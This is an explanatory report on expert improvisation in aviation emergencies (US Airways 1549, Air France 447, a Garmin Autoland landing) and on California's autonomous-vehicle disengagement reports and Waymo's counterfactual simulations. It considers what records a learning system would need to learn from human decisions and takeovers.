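At 225 knots and a glide ratio of 17.25, the aircraft would lose about 1,640 feet in a half-turn with 30 degrees of bank and about 1,160 feet with 45 degrees. It had only about 3,000 feet. The steeper turn loses less height but needs more lift, which raises the stalling speed to about 19 per cent above that in level flight.

Paul and colleagues searched for a path to a runway from the flight's recorded positions at four-second intervals. They tried a glide ratio of 17.25, for an A320 with no thrust, and one of 19, which allows for some remaining power. The table gives the last time, in seconds after the captain's call, at which their program found a path to LaGuardia.

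| Glide ratio | Banking up to 30 degrees | Banking up to 45 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| 17.25 | 16 | 28 |
| 19 | 24 | 36 |

Atkins (2010), in *Emergency Landing Automation Aids*, tested an earlier planning program on the same flight and found that LaGuardia was reachable until about 16 seconds after the aircraft reached its highest point. That point came 19 seconds after the strike, so the limit was about 35 seconds after the strike, close to the longest window that Paul and colleagues found.

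Even the longest of these windows closed before the first officer read out the first checklist item. At that moment the captain was repeating a heading back to the controller.

Paul and colleagues conclude that the crew could have avoided the river if they had been given this information in time. Their results show that a path existed, but not that a pilot could have flown it. They left variations in the wind and pilot error to later work, and the latest paths depend on steep turns by a crew that was already flying slower than it intended. They also put the aircraft's highest point at 3,352 feet, almost 300 feet above the NTSB's figure. At their lower glide ratio, the extra height adds about 1.5 km of glide, so their windows may be too long. But their program found no path to Teterboro, where they had landed in a simulator, so it could also miss possible routes.

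### How to test an improvisation

The case suggests a general test for whether an improvisation was better than its alternatives:

1. Fix what the decision-maker knew at the time. Sullenberger did not know that the engines were beyond recovery, and no commercial engine could have told him.
2. Allow a realistic time to react.
3. Estimate the range of outcomes for each action, including the worst ones.
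4. Compare those ranges, and give the one outcome that actually happened little weight.

A rough calculation shows how the delay changes the verdict. Let q be the chance of reaching the runway, and let D be the number of deaths to expect from ditching. Suppose that a successful runway landing kills nobody, and that falling short kills all 155 people on board and nobody on the ground. Returning is then better only when

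155·(1−q) < D

With an immediate turn, q is about 8/15, so the runway is better if ditching would kill more than about 72 people on average. After a 35-second delay, q is probably close to zero, so the river is better unless ditching would kill almost everyone. The assumption about falling short is pessimistic, because some failed returns might have been survivable. But the calculation leaves out any deaths in Manhattan, which the aircraft would have flown over on a direct return.

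Nobody has measured D. The investigators simulated ditchings and recorded how steeply the aircraft met the water, but a simulator cannot show how many people would have got out alive. The A320's certification assumed a descent angle of half a degree. In 11 of the 12 valid runs, the angle was between 1.5 and 3.6 degrees, and in the real ditching it was 3.4. Other pilots would probably have hit the water about as hard as Sullenberger did. Although D is uncertain, the evidence supports ditching as the choice for a human crew that needed half a minute to decide.

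A machine might have done better to try for the runway. Atkins's program calculates a landing plan in under a second. An automated system that began its turn within a few seconds would have had some chance of reaching a runway, and it could have kept checking whether it could still get there. A system trained to imitate Sullenberger might choose the river every time, even when it had reacted fast enough to land at LaGuardia. Engineers who use expert demonstrations need to know how much time the expert had lost before choosing, because the best action for a slower decision-maker may be wrong for a faster one. Developers of self-driving cars face the same problem when they use counterfactual simulation to judge a driver's takeover.

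The NTSB recommended that manufacturers write a checklist for losing both engines at low altitude. It also recommended that designers of emergency checklists consider "gates", if-then steps that let a crew skip what no longer applies. For example, a crew below 3,000 feet could jump to the later steps. These changes give future crews a procedure for part of what the Flight 1549 crew had to work out for themselves, without requiring them to copy the ditching.

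### Good outcomes and good decisions

Because everyone on board survived, each part of the flight looks better than it was. Over the last 200 feet, the aircraft was 15 to 19 knots below the minimum speed that leaves a proper margin above the stall, though Sullenberger believed he had kept a safe speed. The NTSB attributed the low speed partly to stress and workload. The aircraft hit the water descending at 12.5 feet per second, more than three times the rate assumed in certification. The impact broke open the rear fuselage and let water into the cabin.

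Luck also helped. The river was calm, visibility was good, and the first ferry arrived within about three minutes. The aircraft carried rafts that were not required on this route, and they kept people out of water that was only about 5°C. The captain could see the weather and the river, so he could reasonably take them into account, but he did not cite the rafts as a reason for his choice.

People tend to judge a decision by how it turned out, which psychologists call *outcome bias*. *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) reports five studies in which students read about medical decisions and gambles for money that other people had made under uncertainty, and learned how each had turned out. The students rated the thinking behind the decision, the competence of the person who made it, or their own willingness to let that person decide for them. They gave better ratings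 when the result was good, even though they understood that they had all the relevant information the decision-maker had.

The first of these studies had only 20 participants. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated it with 692 people recruited online and found the effect again. They registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results. These experiments used short written cases, so they do not measure how much outcome bias affects professional accident investigators.

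A good outcome makes it somewhat more likely that the pilot had good reasons, including some that an investigator may not know about. For example, if good decisions succeeded 90 per cent of the time and bad ones 60 per cent, one success would raise the chance that a decision was good from 50 to 60 per cent. Many similar cases would provide stronger evidence, but rare emergencies seldom supply them. Engineers who choose demonstrations by their results will therefore include some bad decisions that happened to succeed and exclude some good ones that failed.

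### The pilot's legal authority

American law lets pilots depart from flight rules in an emergency. The eCFR's *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command* (14 CFR 91.3) makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and the final authority on its operation. If an emergency in flight requires immediate action, the pilot may deviate from any rule in that part of the code, which contains the general flight rules, but only "to the extent required to meet that emergency". The rule does not mention an airline's own checklists.

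Flight 1549 had been cleared to climb to 15,000 feet, which it could not do without thrust. Under the FAA's *Emergency Procedures* (2015), a pilot who uses emergency authority to depart from a clearance must tell air traffic control as soon as possible and obtain a new clearance. Sullenberger told the controller 22 seconds after the strike, but another pilot's transmission drowned out the word "mayday".

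The pilot does not need permission first, but must send the FAA a written report of the deviation if the agency asks for one. Readers will usually know how the flight ended, so to limit outcome bias, the report should explain what the pilot knew at the time and why the alternatives looked worse.

The eCFR's *In-flight emergency* also lets a small drone's remote pilot depart from the drone rules as far as an emergency requires, and the pilot must likewise report the deviation if asked. Both rules give this authority to a human pilot, even one on the ground.

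## Air France 447: pilots improvise and fail

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris stalled at about 38,000 feet and fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Unlike the crews of United 232 and US Airways 1549, the pilots of flight 447 had a procedure for their emergency but did not use it. The response of the pilot at the controls turned a brief instrument fault into a crash.

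France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, had little evidence until a search team recovered the flight recorders from the seabed in May 2011. The BEA published its final report in July 2012.

### What counts as an upset

The FAA's *Airplane Flying Handbook* gives four thresholds for an *aircraft upset*, an unintended departure from normal flight, and crossing any one of them is enough:

- the nose points more than 25 degrees above the horizon
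- the nose points more than 10 degrees below it
- the wings bank more than 45 degrees
- the attitude is within these limits, but the speed is wrong for the conditions

Flight 447 shows why using fixed angles to identify an upset can mislead. While the plane was falling at 10,000 feet a minute, its nose was no more than about 16 degrees above the horizon and its bank reached about 40 degrees, so only its speed showed that this was an upset.

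ICAO's *AUPRTA Rev 3.0* (2017), a revised industry training aid, drops the fixed limits and defines an upset as any moment when the aircraft diverges from what the pilots intend. Under the old definition, instructors would tell pilots to close their eyes, put the simulator into an extreme attitude and have them recover. Under the new definition, pilots are meant to step in as soon as the divergence starts. The new definition is harder to apply to recordings, because a flight recorder does not store what the pilots intend.

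### From a false reading to a stall

The A330 measures airspeed with probes that face the oncoming air. In cloud over the Atlantic, ice crystals probably blocked them, and the speed on the left-hand display dropped from about 275 knots to 60. The autopilot and the automatic thrust disconnected. The flight computers also changed to a mode called alternate law, in which they no longer prevent a stall. The captain had left to rest about ten minutes earlier. The less experienced of the two remaining co-pilots was flying, from the right-hand seat.

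The procedure for unreliable airspeed works because an aircraft held at a given nose angle and thrust settles near a predictable speed. Pilots turn off the automatic systems and the flight directors, the display bars that show where to point the nose. At cruising height, they then hold the nose 5 degrees up with climb power until they can work out which readings to trust. Flight 447 had been cruising with its nose up about 2.5 degrees, so its pilots had to change very little.

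Eleven seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the other co-pilot said "we've lost the speeds". Neither pilot began the procedure. The pilot flying had already started to pull back on the stick, and he raised the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds. His colleague saw that they were climbing and asked him several times to descend. The pilot flying lowered the nose somewhat, but the aircraft kept climbing.

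The energy formula for flight 232's slow oscillation, v² = V² − 2gh, gives a rough estimate of how much speed the climb used up. Flight 447 was moving through the air at about 240 metres per second and climbed about 3,000 feet (914 metres), so without drag or extra thrust it would have slowed to about 200 metres per second. The speed on the instruments fell further, from 275 to 185 knots, partly because an airspeed indicator reads lower in thinner air and partly because a raised nose adds drag.

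A wing's lift depends on the square of that indicated speed and on the *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the air. At the same angle, the wing would produce only about 45 per cent as much lift at 185 knots as at 275, so the angle had to more than double to hold the aircraft up. Past a critical angle, the airflow breaks away from the top of the wing and lift drops. This is a stall, and pilots recover from it by lowering the nose.

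The stall warning made the situation harder to understand.

| Seconds after the disconnection | Stall warning | Pilot flying | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sounds twice, briefly | Pulls the nose up | Level at 35,000 feet |
| 46 | Begins to sound continuously | Keeps pulling up, at full thrust | Still climbing, angle of attack about 6 degrees |
| About 100 | Stops | Holds the stick back and fully left for about 30 seconds | Falling through 35,000 feet, angle of attack above 40 degrees |
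| About 130 | Starts again | Pushes the nose down | Angle of attack falling, but still above 35 degrees |

When the measured speed is below 60 knots, the computers reject the angle-of-attack readings and the stall warning goes silent. In the deepest part of the stall, the air met the probes at such a steep angle that the measured speeds became invalid. When the pilot pushed the nose down, the readings recovered and the warning returned. Anyone who judged the control inputs by the warning would have concluded that pushing forward caused the stall and pulling back cured it. The recordings do not show whether the pilot reasoned this way. A learning system penalized whenever the warning sounded would have had an incentive to pull back.

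The captain returned to the cockpit just before the stall warning stopped after sounding for 54 seconds. He had almost 11,000 flying hours, but he had been out of the cockpit during the climb that explained the stall. The aircraft hit the sea less than three minutes later.

AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) quotes the investigators on the "inappropriate control inputs" that destabilised the flight. The pilot's decision looks poor even given only what he knew, which matters because outcome bias could make the verdict too harsh when everyone died. His speed reading was unreliable for about a minute, but his attitude and height displays still worked and showed a steep climb. The left-hand speed display was wrong for only 29 seconds and recovered before the continuous warning began.

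All three pilots had practised the unreliable-airspeed procedure in a simulator in the 2008–2009 training season. The pilot flying had done so in February 2009, four months before the accident. But the BEA found that they had no training in that procedure at high altitude, where they needed it, or in flying the aircraft by hand there.

The pilot's nose-up input counts as improvisation because it departed from an applicable procedure, though it may have been more of a reflex than a plan. According to a study of startle and surprise published by EASA, the European aviation regulator, a startled pilot may drop even well-learned procedures and do the first thing that comes to mind.

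### Experiments on surprise

Surprise worsens trained pilots' performance in simulators too. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015) describes research by the NASA psychologist Steve Casner with Richard Geven and Kent Williams. They gave 18 airline pilots three emergencies from their regular training, including a stall. Each pilot faced them both in the familiar form used in training and without warning. The pilots responded correctly and almost identically to the familiar versions, but their responses to the unexpected ones were less appropriate and varied widely.

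In *The Effect of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance* (Landman, Groen and colleagues, 2017), twenty airline pilots practised stall recovery in predictable scenarios, then recovered from one stall they expected and one they did not. They had significantly more difficulty following the FAA's recovery steps when the stall was unexpected.

Both experiments suggest that recordings of scheduled training sessions mostly show what experts do after the hard part, which is recognising the problem. An AI agent that learns from these recordings may copy the response accurately and still fail to recognise when to use it.

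More varied practice may help. In another experiment, at Delft University of Technology, two groups of ten airline pilots flew a simulated twin-propeller light aircraft. Every pilot made 14 practice runs with an engine or rudder failure. The first group knew what would fail and repeated the same failure several times in a row. For the second group, the researchers mixed up the failures, varied their timing and the wind, and usually did not say what was coming.

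The pilots then faced a surprise test at an unfamiliar airport. One engine began to lose thrust during the take-off run and fell to 40 per cent, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. The pilots had practised both problems separately but had never had to land with them. Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable practice. Four in the predictable group lost control in the air. Three responded to a loss of roll control by adding power, which made it worse because the engines were producing unequal thrust.

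If the type of practice made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large in fewer than one experiment in 100. However, the groups were small. The test also came soon after the practice, so the experiment did not measure how long the benefit lasts.

The pilots with varied practice had taken longer to identify some of the failures during training. An engineer who chose demonstrators by how quickly they diagnosed faults in training could therefore have picked the group that did worse in the test.

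The benefit also had limits. In a separate test, the airspeed indicator drifted from the true speed by one knot every second. The pilots who identified the fault took about two minutes on average, and the difference between the groups was small enough to be chance. Varied practice had taught them about unequal thrust, but there was no sign that it made them better at handling surprises in general. Flight 447's crew would have needed varied practice with false airspeed readings.

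Pilots in training must normally recover at the first sign of a stall, so they seldom see one develop. Landman (2023) compared pilots who caused a stall themselves and let it develop with pilots who started from a paused simulation and had to recover at once. In a later surprise stall, the first group lowered the nose less aggressively and felt more time pressure. They also recognised the signs of a stall better, though that difference fell just short of statistical significance. Landman concludes that experiencing the whole progression helps, even though it means breaking the procedure in training. The evidence is mixed, because feeling more time pressure is unlikely to help in a real emergency.

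Airlines have also tried teaching pilots a short routine for managing their startle before they act. For *Airline Pilots' Perceived Operational Benefit of a Startle and Surprise Management Method*, Vlaskamp, Landman and colleagues interviewed ten airline pilots about one such routine. Interviews can show whether pilots find the routine usable, but measuring its effect on their flying would take an experiment.

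In July 2026 the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) recommended training in preventing and recovering from loss of control for most charter operators, after an overloaded Bering Air aircraft crashed in icing conditions in Alaska. According to the NTSB's *Bering Air Crash Attributed to Excess Aircraft Weight and Improper Airspeed Management*, the demands on the pilot had eroded his awareness of the situation, and the aircraft slowed until it stalled. The company also routinely flew overweight aircraft, which better stall training would not have fixed.

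### Which flights enter the record

Collections of famous rescues mostly leave out improvisations that failed or made no difference. Accident archives have the opposite bias because they include flight 447 but not crews who deviated from a procedure and landed safely.

A simple formula shows how strong this *selection bias* can be. Let s be the share of improvisations that succeed, a the chance that a success enters a collection, and b the chance that a failure does. The share of successes in the collection is then

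s·a / (s·a + (1−s)·b)

Suppose that 30 per cent of improvisations succeed. If a collection of rescue stories includes 60 per cent of the successes and 10 per cent of the failures, 72 per cent of its cases will be successes. If an accident archive includes every failure and 1 per cent of the successes, only 0.4 per cent of its cases will be successes. An AI system that learned from the stories would improvise too readily, while one that learned from the archive would almost never improvise.

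If engineers knew a and b, they could correct the bias by weighting each success by 1/a and each failure by 1/b, but they rarely know either number. Weighting also can't restore kinds of events that are never recorded, which include most routine successes.

Jon Holbrook and colleagues at NASA have worked to fill this gap. They argued in 2019 that aviation collects most of its safety data from failures, even though crews deal with an aircraft malfunction on about one in five normal flights. The team interviewed pilots and controllers about how they adapt in everyday work, and explored whether routine flight data could reveal these adaptations. Fuller records of this kind would show how often crews met a given fault, how many followed the checklist or departed from it, and what happened to each group. Engineers could then estimate s for that fault directly. Everyday malfunctions are mostly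 mild, though, so even complete records would contain few emergencies as severe as flight 447's.

### A crew that left the automation in charge

A flight in December 2025 led to a rare public argument about an emergency in which nobody was harmed. Garmin's Autoland, a system for small aircraft, chooses an airport, flies there, lands and shuts down the engines. Garmin designed it for when the pilot can no longer fly. A passenger can start it with a button, or it can start by itself.

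On 20 December a Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers was climbing through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado, when the cabin suddenly lost pressure. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) reports the account of the operator, Buffalo River Aviation. The pilots put on their oxygen masks at once, and Autoland engaged automatically. Both pilots were fit to fly, but they left the system in control and monitored it as it flew to Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver, and landed safely. The operator attributed their decision to cloud, mountains, icing and the unknown cause of the pressure loss. Autoland is also all-or-nothing, so the pilots could not take over one task and leave the rest to it.

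In AVBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes (Updated)*, the FAA confirms only that the plane lost contact with air traffic control, the system activated, and the plane landed with two people on board, and says it is investigating. Only the pilots' employer gives their reasons.

Leaving the automatic system in control seemed cautious, but it was arguably a departure from procedure. The Air Current, an aviation news service, reports that the King Air's flight manual supplement restricts Autoland to emergencies caused by pilot incapacitation. The operator relied on the pilot in command's legal authority to deviate from rules in an emergency.

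The restriction reflects how Garmin and the FAA judged the system's safety. When nobody on board can fly, a failed landing is almost certain without Autoland, so even a fairly unreliable system saves lives. The FAA therefore accepted lower reliability than it requires of automatic landing systems on airliners. Fit pilots are unlikely to fail, so Autoland is better than they are only if it is even less likely to fail.

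Monitoring by the pilots changes the comparison. If they could take back control in time and land safely in a fraction r of failures, the risk would be only f·(1−r). But r may be low near the ground. Autoland cannot break off a landing and climb away for another attempt. The manual supplement omits this, so the crew may have relied on autoland as a fallback without knowing one of its main limits.

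In *He Says, She Says*, Joe and Deanna Casey, a married couple who train King Air pilots, disagree about the decision. Joe says the pilots he trains who cope best with a pressure loss take the controls first and use the automation afterwards. He thinks this crew would have been fine without Autoland and worries that others will learn to push buttons instead of flying. Deanna defends the decision as one of several correct ones, although she would probably have flown the aircraft herself. Joe adds that pilots rarely get to analyze a flight in which nobody got hurt.

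By October 2026 more than 2,500 aircraft had the system, but *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) reports only one recorded real-world activation. One success in one attempt is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 3 to 100 per cent. Garmin's test flights are much better evidence that the system can land an aircraft, though they provide less evidence about how pilots will behave with it in an emergency.

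### What a demonstration has to record

An action isn't right just because an expert took it. Flight 447's pilots were qualified airline pilots with recent training for the fault they met, yet the two co-pilots disagreed about what to do. A system that learned to imitate the co-pilot who was flying would learn to pull back on the stick. His colleague's advice to descend was better, but he gave it verbally, so a dataset of control movements would leave it out.

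Engineers therefore need to label more than the pilot's action. The outcome is the most obvious label to add, but it is a poor one on its own. A good recording would also show how the action changed the aircraft's path, as the nose-up input did long before the crash, and the context, including whether the pilot expected the event, which procedure applied and what automation was active.

What the pilot could perceive is the hardest thing to label. Flight 447's recorder stored the speeds shown on the left-hand display and the standby instrument, but not the speed on the right-hand display, which was in front of the pilot flying. A system trained on the recorded speeds would learn to connect his actions with numbers he may never have seen. Even when investigators can reconstruct a display from other data, they can't determine where the pilot was looking.

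The King Air flight would cause two further labelling errors. Autoland announced over the radio that the pilot was incapacitated, so an automatic label based on that message would be false. A recording of the controls would show two pilots doing almost nothing for most of the descent, although their operator said they were watching the system and ready to take over. To teach an AI agent when to leave a fallback alone, engineers would have to record what the crew was checking and what would have made them intervene.

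## California's disengagement reports: what drivers' takeovers record

Test drivers in self-driving cars spend all day watching an automated system and deciding whether to take control from it, as the King Air pilots did once. Since 2014, California has required companies that test such cars on its public roads to report each *disengagement*, which is when autonomous driving ends during a test because the system fails or the driver takes over. By November 2018, the companies had reported almost 160,000 disengagements.

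An engineer who wants a system to learn from human interventions needs a record of the *takeover*, which includes both the moment the human takes control and the actions that follow. California's disengagement reports leave out most of that information.

### What companies had to report

*Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a California State Assembly briefing paper for legislators, gives the old legal definition of a disengagement. When a test driver was on board, it was a deactivation of the autonomous mode because the technology had failed or because safe operation required the driver to take manual control immediately. In a driverless car, it was a deactivation required for the safety of the vehicle, its occupants or the public.

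The rule excluded a lot of driving. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) lists the exclusions in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026). Companies did not have to report tests on private roads, in other states or in simulation. They could also leave out systems below Level 3 on the industry's scale of automation, which only assist a human driver, and all driving under a deployment permit, which a company needs for a commercial service. Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" system, for example, counted as Level 2 when The Robot Report, a trade publication, covered the 2020 data, so its customers' takeovers did not appear. According to CBT News, Tesla logged no autonomous test miles in California in 2025 and only 562 since 2016.

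For each disengagement, the old rule (*Cal. Code Regs. tit. 13 § 227.50*) asked for:

- whether the vehicle was capable of operating without a driver, and whether it had one at the time
- the type of place, such as a freeway, a street or a parking facility
- who started the disengagement: the technology, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger
- a plain-language description of the cause, including weather, road conditions, construction and collisions

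The descriptions could be very short. The Robot Report listed the causes that Waymo gave for its 63 disengagements in 2017. The most common was an "unwanted maneuver", with 19 cases, followed by a "perception discrepancy", with 16. One was "a recklessly behaving road user". A reader can't tell from these phrases whether the driver braked, steered or accelerated, or how close the car was to hitting anything. Two other companies gave even less detail, describing every disengagement that a human started as "operator takeover".

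### Who took over, and why

Khan, LeMaster and Najm, researchers at the US Department of Transportation, analysed the reports for 2022 and 2023 in *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* (2024). They found that human drivers started 86 per cent of the disengagements on average, some out of caution. Only 4 per cent of the reports had a distinct description, because companies pasted the same wording into many entries.

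Khan and colleagues sorted the causes into seven groups.

| Cause | Share of disengagements with a known cause |
|---|---|
| Prediction of what other road users would do | 24% |
| Planning of the car's own path | 21% |
| System faults, including hardware | 17% |
| Perception of objects | 17% |
| Control of the vehicle | 11% |
| Localization, meaning where the car is on its map | 9% |
| Causes outside the driving system | 1% |

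Prediction and planning together account for 45 per cent. In many of these cases the car may have detected everything it needed to and still misjudged what would happen, which is where a skilled driver's judgement should be most useful. The shares are rough, because companies had no common list of causes and a company that files thousands of identical entries heavily influences the totals. Khan and colleagues also warn that their categories describe what the system did badly, and usually not the root cause.

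They also summarise an earlier analysis of the reports from September 2014 to November 2018. Companies recorded 159,840 disengagements and 124 crashes over 3.7 million miles. The earlier researchers had to discard about 147,000 entries, or 92 per cent, because the two companies that filed them wrote only "operator takeover" for human interventions. After further exclusions, such as planned tests and events in parking facilities, 5,731 disengagements remained. Humans had started 75 per cent of those.

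Human drivers started most disengagements in both periods. Their share rose from 75 to 86 per cent, but the mix of companies and the rules for including an entry also changed, so the rise does not show that drivers became more cautious.

### Miles per disengagement

Journalists and campaigners often divide a company's test miles by its disengagements and treat the result as a safety score. Claims Journal (2020) explained that they used these figures, despite the companies' objections, because no other standardized figures were available. The DMV says it did not design the reports for comparing companies.

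Companies drove more than 9 million test miles from December 2024 to November 2025, the latest year with annual figures, and 4.192 million of those were driverless. The DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025) reports 4,498,066 miles for the previous year, of which 552,895 were driverless. In June 2026, 36 companies held permits to test with a driver, down from a peak of 58, and six had received permits to test without one.

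The growth in driverless testing alone distorts the score. Suppose that drivers take over once every 1,000 miles in both years and that driverless cars never disengage. Dividing all the test miles by the disengagements gives about 1,140 miles for the earlier year and about 1,875 for the later one, a rise of 64 per cent with no change in the cars or the drivers.

The disengagement reports don't cover commercial driving. The Assembly's paper puts Waymo's total at 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025. All companies combined reported fewer than 25 million test miles for about the same period, so more than half of Waymo's miles must have been left out of the reports.

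Even among cars with drivers, the score mixes necessary takeovers with precautionary ones. For a hypothetical comparison, let N be the number of necessary takeovers per 10,000 miles and P the number of precautionary ones. Then

miles per disengagement = 10,000 / (N + P)

| Company | N | P | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, whose drivers take over early | 1 | 9 | 1,000 |
| B, whose drivers wait | 2 | 2 | 2,500 |

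Company B's score is two and a half times as good, but its cars get into real trouble twice as often. Company A could improve its score by telling its drivers to wait longer before taking over, which would make its tests more dangerous.

In October 2021, a car Pony.ai was testing hit a road divider and a traffic sign. Federal investigators found that a tiny rounding error had made the software register the car as being in the wrong place and shut itself down. The car crashed within 2.5 seconds of the shutdown. A shutdown like that counts the same in the score as a careful driver taking the wheel on an empty street.

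Routes also affect miles per disengagement. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, reported that the robotaxi developer Nuro's figure fell from 2,044 in 2024 to 646 in 2025, and used the drop to argue that the technology was unproven. The group may be right, but the figure alone can't rule out that Nuro moved its tests to harder streets or told its drivers to intervene sooner.

### The rules adopted in 2026

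On 28 April 2026 the DMV adopted regulations that end disengagement reporting. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* says the DMV no longer considers disengagements "the most meaningful metric" of safety, and accepts the industry's argument that many of them are discretionary or routine. That argument was sound, although the companies had an interest in dropping a figure that embarrassed some of them.

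The same document describes the old rule as covering any deactivation, including routine ones, which is much broader than the legal definition. If the regulator could read its own rule in two ways, companies could too. A company that reported every deactivation would have looked worse than one that reported only those meeting the definition.

Companies testing with a driver must now report each takeover made because a malfunction stops the system from driving reliably. These reports replace disengagement reports, and the DMV's *Order to Adopt* makes them monthly instead of annual. Each gives the date and time, the coordinates to four decimal places (within about 11 metres), a category of cause and a plain-language description. Companies must report a failure even if their simulations predict it would have been harmless.

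The reporting duty begins 120 days after the regulations take effect. The DMV's announcement, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), says some provisions applied immediately and others would follow in stages. If the 120 days ran from adoption, the duty began on 26 August 2026.

Companies must also report their mileage, hard braking by the automated system during tests on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 miles an hour, and immobilizations, in which a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and a human has to drive or retrieve it. According to the Assembly's paper, companies must also report system failures, immobilizations and mileage for commercial services, so the new rules close the largest gap in the old data.

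This is probably an improvement for measuring safety, but partly a loss for learning from drivers. Suppose a test driver sees a cyclist glance over her shoulder, guesses that she is about to swerve, and takes over while the car is still working normally. The old reports counted such takeovers, though they described them badly. Now the company has no malfunction to report, so the takeover goes unreported, even though it may be just the kind of judgement that the software lacks.

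Immobilization reports are better in that they record what people did. A company must state how long the car was stuck, what the company tried first, and whether a remote worker, a driver, a first responder or a tow truck finally moved the car. The form for system failures has no comparable field for the test driver's response.

### Waymo's simulations of what would have happened

A better way to judge a takeover is to estimate what would have happened without it. Waymo published an early attempt in 2020. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, covered 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove with trained operators around Phoenix, Arizona, in 2019, plus 65,000 driverless miles from 2019 and the first nine months of 2020. They used *counterfactual simulation*, a replay of an event in simulation with a different action. Here the different action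 was to leave the software in control:

1. The simulation starts with the car's position, speed and sensor recordings from just before the takeover, and the software version that was driving at the time. It works out where the software would have taken the car over the next few seconds.
2. It compares that path with the recorded paths of everyone else. If they never overlap, it records no contact.
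3. If they do overlap, it replaces the other road user's recorded path with a modelled one. The modelled driver, cyclist or pedestrian notices the danger after a delay, then brakes or swerves within human limits.
4. If the two still touch, it estimates the severity from the speed and angle of the impact and from what the car hit.

Schwall and colleagues explain the third step with an example. A Waymo car slows for a pedestrian standing near a crossing. The operator sees that the pedestrian won't cross, takes over and speeds up again. In the replay, the Waymo car keeps slowing, and the car behind appears to hit it because in reality that car had no need to brake. A real driver would probably have braked, so the simulation has to let the modelled driver brake too.

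The study found 29 simulated contacts and 18 real ones. Two of the 29 were real collisions that would have been worse without the takeover, so Waymo counted them at their simulated severity. In the other 27, the takeover prevented contact.

| Severity | Real contacts | Simulated contacts |
|---|---|---|
| No injury expected | 14 | 16 |
| Minor injury possible, no airbag | 1 | 8 |
| Minor injury possible, airbag in at least one vehicle | 3 | 5 |
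| Severe or life-threatening injury | 0 | 0 |

In one of the airbag cases, a car was driving the wrong way towards the Waymo vehicle late at night. The software would have braked fully and stopped in its lane, and the other car would have hit it at 29 miles an hour. Stopping is the usual safe fallback for an automated vehicle, but here the operator's takeover led to a better result. In four other cases, another vehicle tried to pass on the right while the Waymo vehicle was slowing to turn right. The operators took over, but in simulations without the takeover, the software turned into the other vehicle.

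These demonstrations are useful but very rare. More than 99.9 per cent of the takeovers and other disengagements led to no contact in simulation. If 27 cases were less than 0.1 per cent of the total, there were more than 27,000 disengagements, or at least one every 226 miles. Waymo's California figure for 2017 was one every 5,596 miles. The two figures cover different places, years and software, and they also define disengagement differently. Schwall and colleagues counted every end of autonomous driving, whatever the reason.

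A system that treated all 27,000 takeovers as corrections would therefore learn mostly from moments when its own plan would not have caused a collision. Some of those takeovers were still good, because a driver may also want to avoid a near miss or stop confusing other people. Like other rare exceptions, the few that prevented a collision will barely affect training unless someone first separates them from the rest.

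### How far to trust the simulations

Unlike the simulated returns of US Airways 1549, these replays need no allowance for human reaction time in the car itself, because they test the software at its own speed. They are weakest at simulating how other road users behave. Waymo fitted its models of that behaviour to recordings of real collisions and near-collisions, but each model gives only one response to a given situation. Real people's responses vary, and a driver looking at a phone reacts late or not at all.

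For example, suppose that in each of ten events the driver behind would brake in time on nine occasions out of ten. A model of a typical driver brakes in time every time, so it finds no contacts. If instead pᵢ is the chance of contact in event i, then

expected contacts = p₁ + p₂ + … + p₁₀ = 10 × 0.1 = 1

The single-response model can also predict a crash that most drivers would have avoided. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge both errors and suggest using probabilities in future.

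Waymo did not use the model in every case. For the wrong-way driver, it assumed that the person was badly impaired or tired and would not have reacted at all. This assumption is plausible, but the severity of the simulated crash depends on it. The models are also proprietary, so outside researchers cannot rerun the cases with other assumptions.

The absence of severe contacts is weaker evidence than it looks, because even if they occurred on average once every 2 million miles, a sample of 6.1 million miles would contain none about 5 per cent of the time. Schwall and colleagues say their mileage is too small to estimate how often severe collisions happen.

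As Waymo removed its drivers, it changed the measure it published. A car with nobody in the driver's seat has no takeovers to replay, so its real collisions show directly how the software performs. Waymo (2025) now publishes files that compare its collision counts from September 2020 to June 2025 with benchmarks. These files are better evidence about safety than simulated contacts because nobody has to guess what would have happened, but they contain no demonstrations. As a company relies less on test drivers, it collects fewer takeovers, and human help increasingly comes from people working remotely.

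### What a training record would need

Researchers have begun to train driving models on takeovers, and for that they need much more than either version of California's reports contains.

| Field | Why a learning system needs it | Annual reports until 2026 | System-failure reports since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor recordings from before the takeover | To know what situation the driver responded to | No | If the DMV asks, up to 30 seconds |
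| What the software was about to do | To know what the driver rejected | No | Its braking and steering commands, if the DMV asks |
| The driver's steering, braking and acceleration | This is the action to learn | No | No |
| What the driver noticed, and the reason for acting | To separate necessary, precautionary and routine takeovers | Only if the description includes it | Only if the description includes it |
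| The traffic rule or company instruction that applied | To tell a departure from ordinary compliance | No | No |
| Likely outcomes without the takeover | To judge whether it helped | No | No |
| Similar moments when the driver did not take over | To learn when to leave the system alone | No | No |

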